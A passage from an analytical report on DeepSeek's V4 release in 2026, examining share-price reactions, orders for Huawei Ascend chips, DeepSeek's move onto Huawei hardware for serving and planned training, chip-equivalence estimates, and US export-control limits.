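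This may overstate how much AMD lost by not having early access. After the launch, its engineers could study working SGLang and vLLM code for Nvidia's chips, and InferenceX gave them regular public measurements to work from. With early access in March, they would have had less of this help, and they might have given a confidential model from a Chinese lab a lower priority than one that customers were already asking for.

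AMD's recovery fits Bajarin's remark that tuning now takes weeks, but it does not confirm his explanation. SemiAnalysis credits a small group of engineers by name and does not mention AI coding tools in its account of their work. Its July article suggests that a shortage of chips was limiting AMD's use of these tools, because each coding agent needs chips to test its code on.

InferenceX measured only the actual launch, and no benchmark can show how V4 would have run on Nvidia's or AMD's chips if DeepSeek had given them an early copy in February. Nvidia probably lost little, since its customers had two good engines on release day, although the fivefold gain on the GB300 by June suggests that its engineers could have used the extra weeks. AMD probably lost more, but its 4-bit expert kernel was broken when V4 arrived, so its launch might have been poor even with early access.

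## How investors and chip buyers reacted

Nvidia's share price is a poor guide to what being denied early access to V4 cost the company. Its shares fell 5.5% the day after Reuters reported the exclusion and rose 4.3% on the day V4 came out, but other news explains both moves better. The clearest reactions were in Hong Kong, where the shares of Chinese chip manufacturers jumped on release day and those of two rival AI labs fell. By then, China's biggest internet companies had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips.

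### Separating a share's move from the market's

Most shares move partly because the whole market does. Analysts estimate the rest by subtracting the move they would have expected from the market alone:

$$\text{own move} = r - \beta m$$

Here $r$ is the change in the share's price, $m$ is the change in the index, and $\beta$ is how strongly the share usually responds to the index. On 24 April, SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's Ascend chips, rose 10% in Hong Kong while the Hang Seng index rose 0.2%, according to AASTOCKS's *HSI Reverses to Gain; SMIC and Hua Hong Rally*. Subtracting the index's effect leaves a rise of 9.8 percentage points if $\beta$ is 1, or 9.6 if $\beta$ is 2.

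The choice of $\beta$ matters much more on a turbulent day. On 2 March SMIC fell 4.7% and the Hang Seng 2.1%. A $\beta$ of 1 leaves 2.6 points of SMIC's fall unexplained, while a $\beta$ of 2 leaves about half a point.

The table uses a $\beta$ of 1 throughout.

| Date (2026) | Share | Change | Index | Change in index | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Nvidia | −5.5% | Nasdaq | −1.2% | −4.3 |
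| 2 March | SMIC | −4.7% | Hang Seng | −2.1% | −2.6 |
| 3 March | SMIC | −4.3% | Hang Seng | −1.1% | −3.2 |
| 24 April | Nvidia | +4.3% | Nasdaq | +1.6% | +2.7 |
| 24 April | AMD | +14% | Nasdaq | +1.6% | +12 |
| 24 April | SMIC | +10% | Hang Seng | +0.2% | +10 |
| 24 April | Hua Hong | +15.2% | Hang Seng | +0.2% | +15.0 |
| 24 April | MiniMax | −9.4% | Hang Seng | +0.2% | −9.6 |
| 24 April | Zhipu | −9.0% | Hang Seng | +0.2% | −9.2 |

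The subtraction removes the effect of market-wide news, but not of other news about the company or its industry, of which there was a lot on all three occasions.

### February: the Reuters report and Nvidia's results

Reuters published its story on Wednesday 25 February, the day Nvidia announced its quarterly results. Revenue was $68.1 billion, up 73% from a year earlier and about $2 billion more than Wall Street had expected, according to Asianet Newsable. On Thursday the shares nevertheless had their worst day since the previous April.

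BNN Bloomberg's *The worst day for Nvidia’s stock since last spring* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives two reasons for the fall. Nvidia had beaten forecasts so often that doing so again no longer impressed investors, and they increasingly worried that its customers would cut AI spending. The report doesn't mention DeepSeek. It attributes more than four-fifths of the S&P 500's fall that day to Nvidia. The rest of the index lost only about 0.1%, so the problem was specific to Nvidia.

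The Reuters story may have added a little to the fall, since both pieces of news arrived on the same day and their effects cannot be separated. But it gave investors little reason to expect lower sales. Beijing had already blocked the H20, and on the Tuesday a Commerce Department official had told Congress that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese customers.

MiniMax's shares moved the other way on the Thursday and were up 5.6% at one point, on a day when the Hang Seng lost 1.4%. The DeepSeek story may not explain the rise, because MiniMax had upgraded its AI agent that morning and Goldman Sachs had described the company as growing rapidly, according to GMT8 Press' *MINIMAX(00100) rose more than 6% during the day*.

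### March: the expected launch

Just before the last weekend of February, the Financial Times forecast that V4 would launch in the first week of March. That weekend Cambricon, which the newspaper had named as one of DeepSeek's partners, reported preliminary results for 2025. Its *2025 年度业绩快报公告* (2026), dated 28 February, shows revenue up 453% to 6.5 billion yuan and a profit of 2.06 billion yuan, after a loss the year before. Any rise in Cambricon's shares the following week could have come from those results as easily as from V4.

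The United States and Israel also launched strikes on Iran. On Monday 2 March, Hong Kong's technology index fell to a 10-month low, according to Caixin's *Hong Kong Stocks Slide as Mideast Strikes Spur Risk Aversion* (2026). RTHK's *HK stocks plunge as Shanghai hits 10-year high* (2026) reported that investors in Shanghai, however, bought energy, gold and defence shares, and the market there closed at a 10-year high. The Hang Seng fell again on Tuesday and Wednesday, losing about 5% over the three days. It recovered slightly on Thursday, according to Trading Economics' *Hang Seng Rises 0.3% at Close* (2026).

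SMIC lost about 9% over the Monday and Tuesday, nearly three times as much as the Hang Seng. Investors who expected V4 to increase demand for Huawei's chips had a reason to own SMIC, but the fall is unlikely to reflect disappointment that V4 hadn't appeared, since most of the forecast week still lay ahead. Xiaomi, which had nothing to gain from V4's arrival, fell by about as much, losing 5.2% on Monday (Trading Economics, *Hang Seng Tumbles to Finish at 6-Week Low*, 2026) and 4.4% on Tuesday (Trading Economics, *Hang Seng Falls to Two-Month Low on Iran War Fallout*).

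The delay to V4 would have been hard to detect in share prices even in a calm week. DeepSeek had never announced a release date, so investors did not learn on any single day that the model was late.

### April: release day in Hong Kong

On 24 April the Hong Kong market hardly moved, but chip shares rose sharply. Hua Hong, a contract manufacturer like SMIC, gained 15.2%. The AI chip designers Iluvatar CoreX and Biren gained 9.5% and 4%. AASTOCKS attributed the surge to V4's adaptation to Chinese chips. Bloomberg did too, saying investors expected more demand for Chinese AI hardware, according to Oninvest's *DeepSeek has released a new "competitor to ChatGPT and Claude*. The article's figures are slightly lower, presumably because they date from before the close.

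V4 probably caused much of this rise, but excellent results from the American chipmaker Intel also contributed. Intel announced them on Thursday evening in the United States, before trading began in Hong Kong on Friday. ASMPT, which makes equipment for packaging chips, rose 6.9% that Friday, its eleventh gain in a row.

The rally continued on Monday 27 April, when an index of Hong Kong semiconductor shares rose more than 5%, according to Dolphin Research's *DeepSeek-V4 open-sourced, igniting the AI compute supply chain* (2026). GMT8 Press' *A broad semiconductor rally erupts as a RMB 600 billion leader surges* lists V4 first among three causes of a rally in the days after the release, ahead of the wider shift from foreign to Chinese suppliers. But share indices in South Korea and Taiwan also reached new highs on 27 April, which Baptista attributed to broad optimism about AI.

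Cambricon's shares rose by 20% on 30 April, the most that the exchange allows in a day, to a record 1,699.96 yuan, after the company reported that first-quarter profit had nearly tripled, according to Yicai's *Cambricon's Stock Soars to Record High* (2026). The 20% rise implies that the shares had closed at about 1,417 yuan the day before, 11% below their previous record from August 2025. So the launch of V4 had not taken Cambricon's shares to a new high, even though the company had worked on the model beforehand.

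Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese labs that compete with DeepSeek and had listed in Hong Kong in January, each fell about 9% on the day V4 was released. Investors may have feared a cheap new rival, but they also had other reasons to sell. Tencent had released its own open model the day before, and the White House had just accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale.

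MiniMax and Zhipu shares were also unusually volatile. According to Gordon, MiniMax had risen 370% and Zhipu 700% since listing. Agreements with early shareholders kept at least 90% of Zhipu's shares off the market until January 2027, so even modest selling could move the price sharply.

JPMorgan considered the falls an overreaction, according to Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek 'Shocks' Knowledge Atlas and MINIMAX-W* (2026), which calls Zhipu by its formal English name, Knowledge Atlas. Its analysts argued that V4 had shown Huawei's chips could run a very large model, which would ease the shortage of computing power holding back all Chinese labs. They also saw no sign that DeepSeek was undercutting Zhipu, whose GLM-5.1 cost only two cents more per million output tokens than V4-Pro. In Code Arena, a public ranking of coding models, GLM-5.1 was fifth and V4-Pro fourteenth.

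The argument is reasonable, but the bank's own price targets support it only for MiniMax. Its HK$1,100 target for MiniMax was 41% above the closing price. Its HK$950 target for Zhipu was less than 2% above the close of HK$935, which left little room for a recovery from the supposed overreaction.

### April: release day in the United States

Nvidia rose 4.3% on 24 April to close at a record $208.27, for a market value of $5.06 trillion (Song 2026, *Nvidia Hits Record High Again, Reclaims $5 Trillion Market Cap*). The rise added about $210 billion to the company's value. Song attributes it to Intel's results, as does CNBC's *Nvidia stock closes at record, pushing market cap past $5 trillion*, which adds that investors were buying chip shares before the big cloud companies reported results. Intel rose 23.6%, its best day since 1987 (Choe 2026, *Intel’s blowout quarter just sparked its best day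 since 1987*).

Nvidia beat the Nasdaq by 2.7 points that day but did much worse than AMD and Qualcomm, which rose 14% and 11%, according to TIKR's *Nvidia Stock Hits Record Highs As Market Cap Crosses $5 Trillion*. Intel's results are a simpler explanation for AMD's larger gain than V4, since DeepSeek had reportedly denied AMD early access too. AMD competes with Intel in ordinary computer processors, so Intel's results were more relevant to AMD's business than to Nvidia's.

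### Why V4 did not repeat the R1 shock

Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, when its shares fell 17% after R1's release, according to The Next Web. The reaction in April 2026 was very different. R1 had made investors wonder whether AI needed so many chips at all, which threatened Nvidia's sales everywhere, whereas Huawei's head start with V4 mattered mainly to the choice of chips in China.

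Analysts' most common explanation was that investors learned little from V4 that they didn't already know. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of Ankura China Advisors told Baptista that the "wow factor" had come the year before and was "already priced in". Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said share prices now allowed for new competitors. Ivan Su of Morningstar made a similar point to CNBC, according to Oninvest. The press had been reporting V4's support for Huawei's chips since February. But this can't be the whole explanation if V4 also caused moves of around 10% in Hong Kong. Investors there evidently learned something on release day, perhaps that the model existed, worked on Ascend chips and would get cheaper once Huawei shipped more of them.

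Nvidia also had few Chinese sales left to lose. Weijin (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4: A Need for Reassessment*, saw the American and Chinese AI industries as much less connected than in 2025. This separation best explains why there was no visible reaction to the exclusion itself. If Nvidia could not sell its best chips in China anyway, poor support for a Chinese model there would cost it little in the short run. The separation does less to explain why investors ignored V4's low price, since anyone in the world could download the model.

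Rising demand for computing power explains that better. DeepSeek was short of chips when it launched V4. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited usage because they could not keep up with demand, and Chinese labs had done the same, according to Gordon. Investors who saw these shortages had little reason to think a more efficient model would leave Nvidia's chips unsold.

Investors also stayed calm partly because V4 stood out less than R1 had. Baptista cited the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which placed V4-Pro among the leading open models but not clearly ahead of the others, whereas R1 had seemed to move well ahead of its Chinese rivals. This does not explain why Nvidia's shares rose.

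The exclusion may have cost Nvidia more than its share price showed that day, because prices move less on news that investors already half expect. As an invented example, suppose that losing the Chinese market for good would reduce Nvidia's value by 5%, and that investors already thought this 90% likely. The share price would then include a 4.5% discount before V4 appeared. If V4 removed all remaining doubt, the price would fall by only another 0.5%. That would be a tenth of the true cost, and nobody could pick it out on a day when the whole Nasdaq moved three times as much.

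A share price also reflects only what shareholders expect to gain or lose, so it doesn't measure harm to customers, such as the weeks that users of AMD's chips waited for V4-Pro to run at a reasonable speed.

### Orders for Huawei's chips

Chip orders are more direct evidence of demand than share prices, but they don't show that the chips were delivered or installed in working servers. In 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies rushed to order $16 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Liu in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. The US and Chinese governments both interrupted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip that year, so an order did not guarantee delivery.

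Interest in Huawei's Ascend 950PR began well before V4's release. Huawei gave customers samples in January, and their tests went well enough that ByteDance and Alibaba were planning orders by March, according to Reuters. On 3 April, The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of the chips to prepare for V4, which they wanted to sell through their cloud services and build into their own products. It cited five people with direct knowledge of the purchases, unusually many for a story about V4. A week later, the Chinese outlet Chuangzhiji named the same three buyers and gave similar figures, according to CnTechPost, but it may have been repeating The Information.

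The five people also said these orders had pushed up the 950PR's price by 20% in a few weeks. The Information didn't specify whether Huawei or resellers had raised the price. The increase came before V4's release, so it reflects buyers' expectations of the model rather than their response to it. Part of the increase may also have come from higher costs, since memory chips were scarce.

After the release, demand for the 950 chips "surged", according to three people cited by Reuters on 29 April. They said ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were contacting Huawei about new orders. Two of them said cloud companies and firms that rent out AI chips were also trying to buy. Huawei and the three internet companies did not respond to requests for comment.

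This is good evidence that interest grew, but Reuters gave no quantity or value for any new order, so we can't say how much V4's release added to earlier orders. Buyers also had other motives, since the 950PR was considerably faster than Nvidia's H20, and the better H200 still wasn't reaching China.

Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026. The three companies' early orders were for "hundreds of thousands", which means at least 200,000, or more than a quarter of that total. Huawei could not quickly make more, so extra demand would mostly have lengthened the queue or raised the price.

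Alibaba and Tencent started selling access to V4 through their clouds on release day, with Tencent using servers in both China and Singapore. Huawei was only starting to mass-produce the 950PR that month, so the two companies must have run V4 mainly on chips they already had. Their launches confirm that they wanted to offer V4, the reported purpose of their Huawei chip orders, but don't show that Huawei had delivered those chips.

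Later financial results suggest that demand for Chinese-made chips was real. In August, SMIC reported that its second-quarter profit had risen 262% from a year earlier, and Hua Hong reported a rise of 386%. Both credited demand from AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). The 950PR was due to enter mass production in the first month of that quarter, but the profits include sales to all of the two companies' customers, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from Huawei, let alone from V4.

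## DeepSeek's wider use of Huawei chips after the release

DeepSeek moved more of its work onto Huawei's new chips while China's internet companies queued for them. By December 2026 it was using the Ascend 950DT to answer live requests to its newest model and had published much of the code for doing so. There is still no public evidence that it has pre-trained a released model on Huawei's chips.

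In the table, "done" means DeepSeek itself published the software or announced the step, "reported" means the information comes from other people's accounts, and "planned" means the step had not happened by early December.

| Date (2026 unless stated) | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek serves part of its V4 traffic on Huawei's chips | Reported |
| June | A group that includes Huawei post-trains V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs | Reported |
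| July | DeepSeek has an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips | Reported, from a leaked transcript |
| 30 September | DeepSeek publishes Ascend versions of its kernel libraries | Done |
| 1 December | DeepSeek publishes DeepInfer and says V4.1-Flash is serving users on the 950 | Done |
| No firm date | A data centre with 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | Planned, according to press reports |
| 2027 | Training V5 on the Ascend 950 | Planned, according to press reports |

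### The forecast of lower prices

At launch, DeepSeek expected V4-Pro's high price to fall and its limited availability to improve in the second half of the year, when Huawei's 950 supernodes would "ship at scale", as Chow and Chen quoted the company. The English text of DeepSeek's announcement doesn't include this remark.

V4-Pro's price fell sharply much earlier than that. DeepSeek introduced a 75% discount that was due to end on 31 May, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek made its 75% discount permanent. The AI price war just escalated*, and made it permanent on 23 May. In August, during the half-year when DeepSeek had expected prices to drop, it raised them. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) lists the new rates, which are higher from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time.

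The table shows V4-Pro's prices in yuan per million tokens. Cached input is text the service processed in an earlier request. The last column shows the cost of a hypothetical coding agent's request with 100,000 input tokens, 95% of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens.

| Period | Cached input | New input | Output | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 24 April | 0.10 | 12 | 24 | 0.094 |
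| After the 75% cut | 0.025 | 3 | 6 | 0.023 |
| From 17 August, off-peak | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0.050 |
| From 17 August, peak | 0.30 | 9 | 27 | 0.101 |

The 1,100% in Caixin Global's headline is the rise in the peak price of cached input. A customer who used V4-Pro evenly around the clock would pay an average of 17.4 yuan per million output tokens. That is 27% less than at launch but almost three times the price in June.

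V4-Flash's output price rose from $0.28 per million tokens at launch to $0.66 off-peak and $1.32 at peak times, according to Rai (2026) in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*.

Neither change reliably indicates how many chips Huawei had delivered. DeepSeek did not disclose whether a larger supply of Ascend 950s had made the May price cut possible, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026). Huawei had begun mass-producing the 950PR only in April, so competition for customers is at least as likely a reason for the cut.

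DeepSeek said the August price rise was meant "to allocate resources more reasonably". Charging double at busy times moves work to quieter hours, which mainly helps a company whose chips are overloaded at the peak. But DeepSeek was also raising money and preparing to list its shares, as Rai noted, so it had reason to show investors more revenue.

Other evidence suggests that computing power was still scarce that summer. Huawei first exhibited a working 950 supernode in July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) describes a wall of black cabinets with 1,024 chips that together deliver one exaflops (a billion billion operations a second) in FP8. At the same event, a senior vice-president of Moore Threads, which sells AI chips and so benefits from the impression of scarcity, said that demand for computing power exceeded supply.

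DeepSeek could also ease the shortage by improving its smaller models. The final V4-Flash, released on 31 July, had the same architecture and size as the April preview but more post-training. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek said the final V4-Flash substantially outperformed the V4-Pro preview on several agent and coding benchmarks. Customers who switched from V4-Pro to V4-Flash would use about a quarter as many active parameters per token.

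In September DeepSeek announced that it would answer all V4-Pro requests with V4.1-Flash from the 14th. It dropped the plan before it took effect, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor of AI computing services. V4-Pro therefore seems to have stayed available. This makes it more likely that the "V4-Pro" a LobeHub developer tested in November was a newer version of that model.

### Post-training V4-Pro on the 910C

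On 5 June the Shenzhen government announced on social media that a research team had used Huawei's older 910C chips to post-train V4-Pro. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) lists the members as Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. DeepSeek is not listed, and the team didn't need its help because V4-Pro has open weights. Tom's Hardware called the team "Huawei-led", but the government described the work as a joint project.

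The team used at least 1,000 chips for "full-parameter" post-training, which adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters. This takes far more memory than methods that leave the original model unchanged and train only a small set of added parameters. In a common method of full-parameter training, each parameter needs 16 bytes: two for the parameter, two for its correction, and 12 for a precise copy and two running averages. For V4-Pro, that comes to 25.6 terabytes, the entire memory of 200 of Huawei's 910C chips, before the chips store any intermediate results.

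According to the Shenzhen announcement, post-training demands several times as much computing and communication as inference. Feng reports no training time, amount of data or test scores, so readers can't tell from the announcement how efficiently the chips ran or whether the model improved.

Post-training is easier than pre-training mainly because it involves much less data. At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier, 1,000 Ascend 910C chips would need about 480 days to pre-train V4-Pro on its 33 trillion tokens. If the Shenzhen team trained on 10 billion tokens, an invented but plausible amount, the same chips would need about three and a half hours. Generating answers for reinforcement learning would take additional time.

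A shorter job also gives chips less time to fail, and the team started from a model that already worked. Still, updating every parameter of such a large model requires the chips to exchange corrections at each step, as in pre-training. If the announcement is accurate, the team got Huawei's training software to do this on about 1,000 chips. DeepSeek would need to do the same on many more chips for weeks.

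### The leaked transcript

In July Liang Wenfeng privately answered potential investors' questions for about four hours, and a transcript later spread online. Cunningham describes its contents as things Liang "reportedly" said. On 25 July Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated that the confidential discussions had become public. The leak was therefore probably real, though Bloomberg's report doesn't confirm every number in the circulated copies.

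According to the transcript, DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. An allocation may include chips Huawei had promised but not delivered. It is also unclear which chips Liang meant. He mentioned the 950 series to the investors, but in July Huawei had only recently started making the 950PR in volume, and the 950DT was not yet due. DeepSeek had previously served its models on 910Cs.

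Cunningham estimated how much text such a fleet could process in a day, counting both the tokens it reads and those it writes.

| Model served | Theoretical maximum (trillion tokens a day) | More realistic range (trillion tokens a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly V4-Flash | 24 | 11–17 |
| Only V4-Pro | 6.9 | 3.1–4.8 |

He estimated demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, based on its prices and estimated revenue and excluding the free chatbot. A fleet that mostly ran V4-Flash could meet all of that demand and have capacity left for post-training, while one that ran only V4-Pro would meet less than half of the upper estimate. If these figures are roughly right, they help explain why DeepSeek limited access to V4-Pro and kept improving its Flash models.

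### Whether four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's

Cunningham then tested Liang's four-to-one ratio by comparing the Ascend 950DT with the GB300, one of Nvidia's fastest Blackwell chips. The ratio varies with the workload. The last column below converts each ratio into the number of GB300s that 16,000 Ascend 950DTs would match.

| Comparison | 950DTs needed to match one GB300 | GB300s matched by 16,000 |
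|---|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | About 2 | 8,000 |
| Inference, estimated | 2.9–3.3 | 4,800–5,500 |
| Liang's ratio | 4 | 4,000 |
| Peak arithmetic in the same number format | About 5 | 3,200 |
| Training, estimated | 8–10 | 1,600–2,000 |

The ratio for inference falls between those for memory and arithmetic because decode depends mainly on memory and prefill mainly on arithmetic. Cunningham estimates a worse ratio for training than for memory or arithmetic, expecting an Ascend cluster to lose more time to communication, failures and restarts.

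Cunningham also made a rough check against an InferenceX test, in which a rack of 72 GB300s had a capacity of 79 billion tokens a day, or about 1.1 billion per chip. His realistic range for V4-Pro on Ascend works out to 190 to 300 million tokens a day per chip, so a GB300 would equal about four to six Ascends. At his theoretical maximum for Ascend, it would equal 2.5. His final estimate is three to five, and he notes that the test favoured Nvidia because it used shorter prompts, faster settings and software tuned for Nvidia's chips.

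So Liang's ratio is reasonable for inference and far too generous for training. But these are estimates from a model of the hardware, and Cunningham had no 950DT to test. The ratio of two for memory size also assumes the 144 GB version that Huawei promised in 2025. The GB300 has three times as much memory as the 96 GB version in Huawei's eight-chip server.

Cunningham estimates that Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300, and that Huawei's 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT. An operator with enough space and electricity could therefore make up for slow chips by installing more of them, at least for inference.

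The July allocation was modest for training. Even if all the chips had been 950DTs, they would at best have matched the low end of Unemployment Labs' best estimate for V4-Pro, and using them all for training would have left no Huawei chips to serve customers.

### LongCat 2.0 as a comparison

Meituan's LongCat 2.0, reportedly trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, is the best evidence that a Chinese company can pre-train a model of V4-Pro's size without Nvidia. Meituan did not say who made the chips. It trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens, and the model uses an average of about 48 billion parameters per token.

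Cunningham narrowed down the possible chips using Meituan's statement that they had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series. Huawei's older 910B, with 64 GB, fits, but so do comparable chips from other Chinese makers, so LongCat may not be a success for Huawei.

If Meituan's chips were like the 910B, its run took about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. Unemployment Labs' best estimate for V4-Pro is 120,000 to 230,000 Blackwell chip-days for almost the same amount of arithmetic. On these estimates, Meituan would have needed roughly 7 to 14 times as many chip-days, which is close to Cunningham's separate ratio for training.

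Meituan compensated for weak chips in several ways:

- It grouped them into "superpods" of up to 48 machines with fast internal links, which it says raised training throughput by about 30%.
- It divided the work across the cluster in six different ways.
- It put 135 billion of the parameters into a table of common token patterns, which the model looks up instead of computing.

Meituan also says that the training run finished without a rollback (going back to an earlier version of the model) or an unrecoverable jump in the model's error rate. Some hardware very probably failed during the run, since a cluster of 50,000 chips would have a failure about every 53 minutes if each chip broke down once every five years. Meituan has not published the failure rate, the length of the run or how much of the chips' peak speed it achieved.

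LongCat performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, according to outside benchmarks that Cunningham cites. Meituan's run is therefore evidence that Chinese chips can train a model of this level, though it took a large number of them. DeepSeek's reported allocation was less than a third the size of Meituan's cluster, though some of DeepSeek's chips may have been faster.

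### The September code release

On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend support for five of its own projects and for TileLang, an open-source language that the tile-ai group develops. Shan and Patel list the five as DeepGEMM (matrix multiplication), DeepEP (communication between experts), FlashMLA (attention), TileKernels and DeepSelect. Until then, Huawei and other developers had to write or adapt the Ascend kernels.

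The release benefits Huawei beyond DeepSeek's own models because other labs can build on kernels that a leading lab wrote. Shan and Patel call the release an "artifact" of a trade in which Huawei provides chips and DeepSeek provides engineering.

Shan and Patel also examined an Ascend 950PR. They worked out its structure with a test called a pointer chase, in which each memory location contains the address of the next one to read. The chip can't start a read until the previous one has finished, so the test measures the delay of a single read.

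The delay was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies of the test running at once, 182 with 56, and 391 with 64. The jump between 56 and 64 suggests that the chip can run 56 copies at a time and that any others wait for a second round. This fits a chip with 28 matrix cores and two vector cores for each of them.

Next, they ran the test on each core separately and compared how long the cores took to reach the same addresses. The cores fell into two groups, matching the chip's two pieces of silicon. Some data is evidently closer to one group than the other, so programmers may gain speed by keeping data near the cores that use it.

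The chip they tested is only one of many versions. Shan and Patel think there are so many because only a fraction of Huawei's compute dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Chipmakers commonly switch off faulty parts of a die and sell it as a slower product. Huawei seems to grade its memory in the same way and to pair weaker memory with weaker dies, whereas Nvidia grades only the dies. The number of 950s a company owns is therefore only a rough measure of its computing power. By Huawei's published figures, 100,000 of the promised 950DTs would have 25% more peak FP8 speed and 50% more memory than 100,000 of the version in its eight-chip server.

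Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. That forecast rests more on DeepSeek's need for chips and the pressure to use Chinese ones than on their timing tests, which aren't directly relevant to it.

### DeepInfer

On 1 December, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the framework it uses to serve its models. The framework runs the kernels, groups requests for processing, manages memory and coordinates the chips. The published version supports V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

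The inference code provides only "offline inference", according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Offline inference usually means running a prepared set of prompts instead of answering requests as users send them. If that is what the article means, developers can use the code to run the model efficiently but would have to add their own system for handling live requests.

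DeepSeek also released figures from two hours of its own service on 950DT machines. The average request had about 98,000 tokens of input. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and the model generated about 138 tokens a second for each user after that, according to TechNode. This output speed is almost seven times what SGLang reported for V4-Flash on Huawei's older chips, although the model, chips and software were all different.

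The wait was short because most of the input in DeepSeek's service was already cached. A customer who sent a long document for the first time would wait longer. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each input token, so processing 98,000 new tokens would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or two seconds on one 950DT at its peak speed.

DeepSeek also calculated that each card earned 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. This can't be converted into an output speed without knowing the mix of tokens. If all the revenue came from output, at $0.60 per million tokens, the card would have to generate about 8,100 tokens a second. If instead 95% of each request's input was cached and the answer was 500 tokens long, more than half the revenue would come from uncached input at the prices Yotta Labs lists, and the card would generate only about 1,900 tokens a second.

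Chu reports a claim that DeepInfer reaches "first-tier global performance" on Ascend in both speed and cost, but gives no comparable figures for Nvidia's chips. Outsiders with Ascend 950s can now test the claim. The release is much better evidence than Huawei's launch-day announcements, because DeepSeek's business depends on the service working and the code is public. DeepInfer's support for Blackwell also suggests that DeepSeek's engineers had some access to those chips, perhaps in data centres abroad.

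On 2 December shares in four Chinese companies connected with Huawei's computing business rose by the daily limit. Chu links the gains to DeepInfer. For two of them, Changshan Beiming and Talkweb, it was the fifth such rise in a row, so their rally had started on 26 November, three trading days before DeepSeek's announcement. Unless news of the release had leaked, it can't have started that rally, though it may have prolonged it.

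### Plans for a larger cluster and V5

In September Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was planning a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, ten times the allocation in the leaked transcript. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* describes the plan as a gigawatt-scale cluster. A gigawatt is surprisingly high for 160,000 chips. Cunningham estimated that 16,000 chips in Huawei's older supernodes would need about 23 megawatts, and at the same rate the new site would need about 230 megawatts. Newer chips may use more power, and the gigawatt figure could also refer to the site's eventual size.

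By Cunningham's ratios, the cluster would match about 50,000 GB300s for inference and 16,000 to 20,000 for training. It would have more than enough computing power to pre-train a model larger than V4-Pro. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could pre-train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, the central estimate for 160,000 chips would be 15 days. In practice training would take longer than that, because larger clusters lose more time to communication and failures.

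DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes this to a 3 November story in STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial news outlet, which cited several industry sources, who may not work at DeepSeek or Huawei. Li, who may have relied on the same story, wrote the next day, giving 2027 as the possible date and calling the Ascend 950 the "core" training hardware. By that description, DeepSeek could still use Nvidia's chips for some of the work.

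The plan is plausible. It matches what Liang reportedly told investors about training on Chinese chips, and the 950, unlike the 910C, supports the FP8 format that DeepSeek trains in. But DeepSeek needs Huawei to deliver a new chip in very large numbers, and DeepSeek's last known attempt to train a major model on Ascend, in 2025, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia's chips, and it may do the same with V5 if the new cluster is late or unreliable.

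## The dispute over US export controls

Critics argue that US export controls pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei. Defenders reply that the controls left DeepSeek short of chips and behind its American rivals, as intended. V4 offers some support for each view. But in 2026 Washington agreed to let Chinese companies buy a good Nvidia chip and Beijing kept most of the supply out, so US policy alone can't explain the shortage or the turn to Huawei.

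### What could legally reach China in February 2026

When Reuters reported that DeepSeek had withheld V4 from Nvidia, a Chinese company could legally buy Nvidia's H200 if the exporter had a US licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, set out the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). From 15 January, the bureau reviewed applications for such chips case by case, whereas it had previously presumed it would refuse them.

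A chip's memory bandwidth had to be below 6,500 GB/s and its "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by how many bits each number has. The H200 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 16,000, and it reads 4,800 GB/s, so it is under both limits. A standard Blackwell exceeds both, with a TPP of about 40,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

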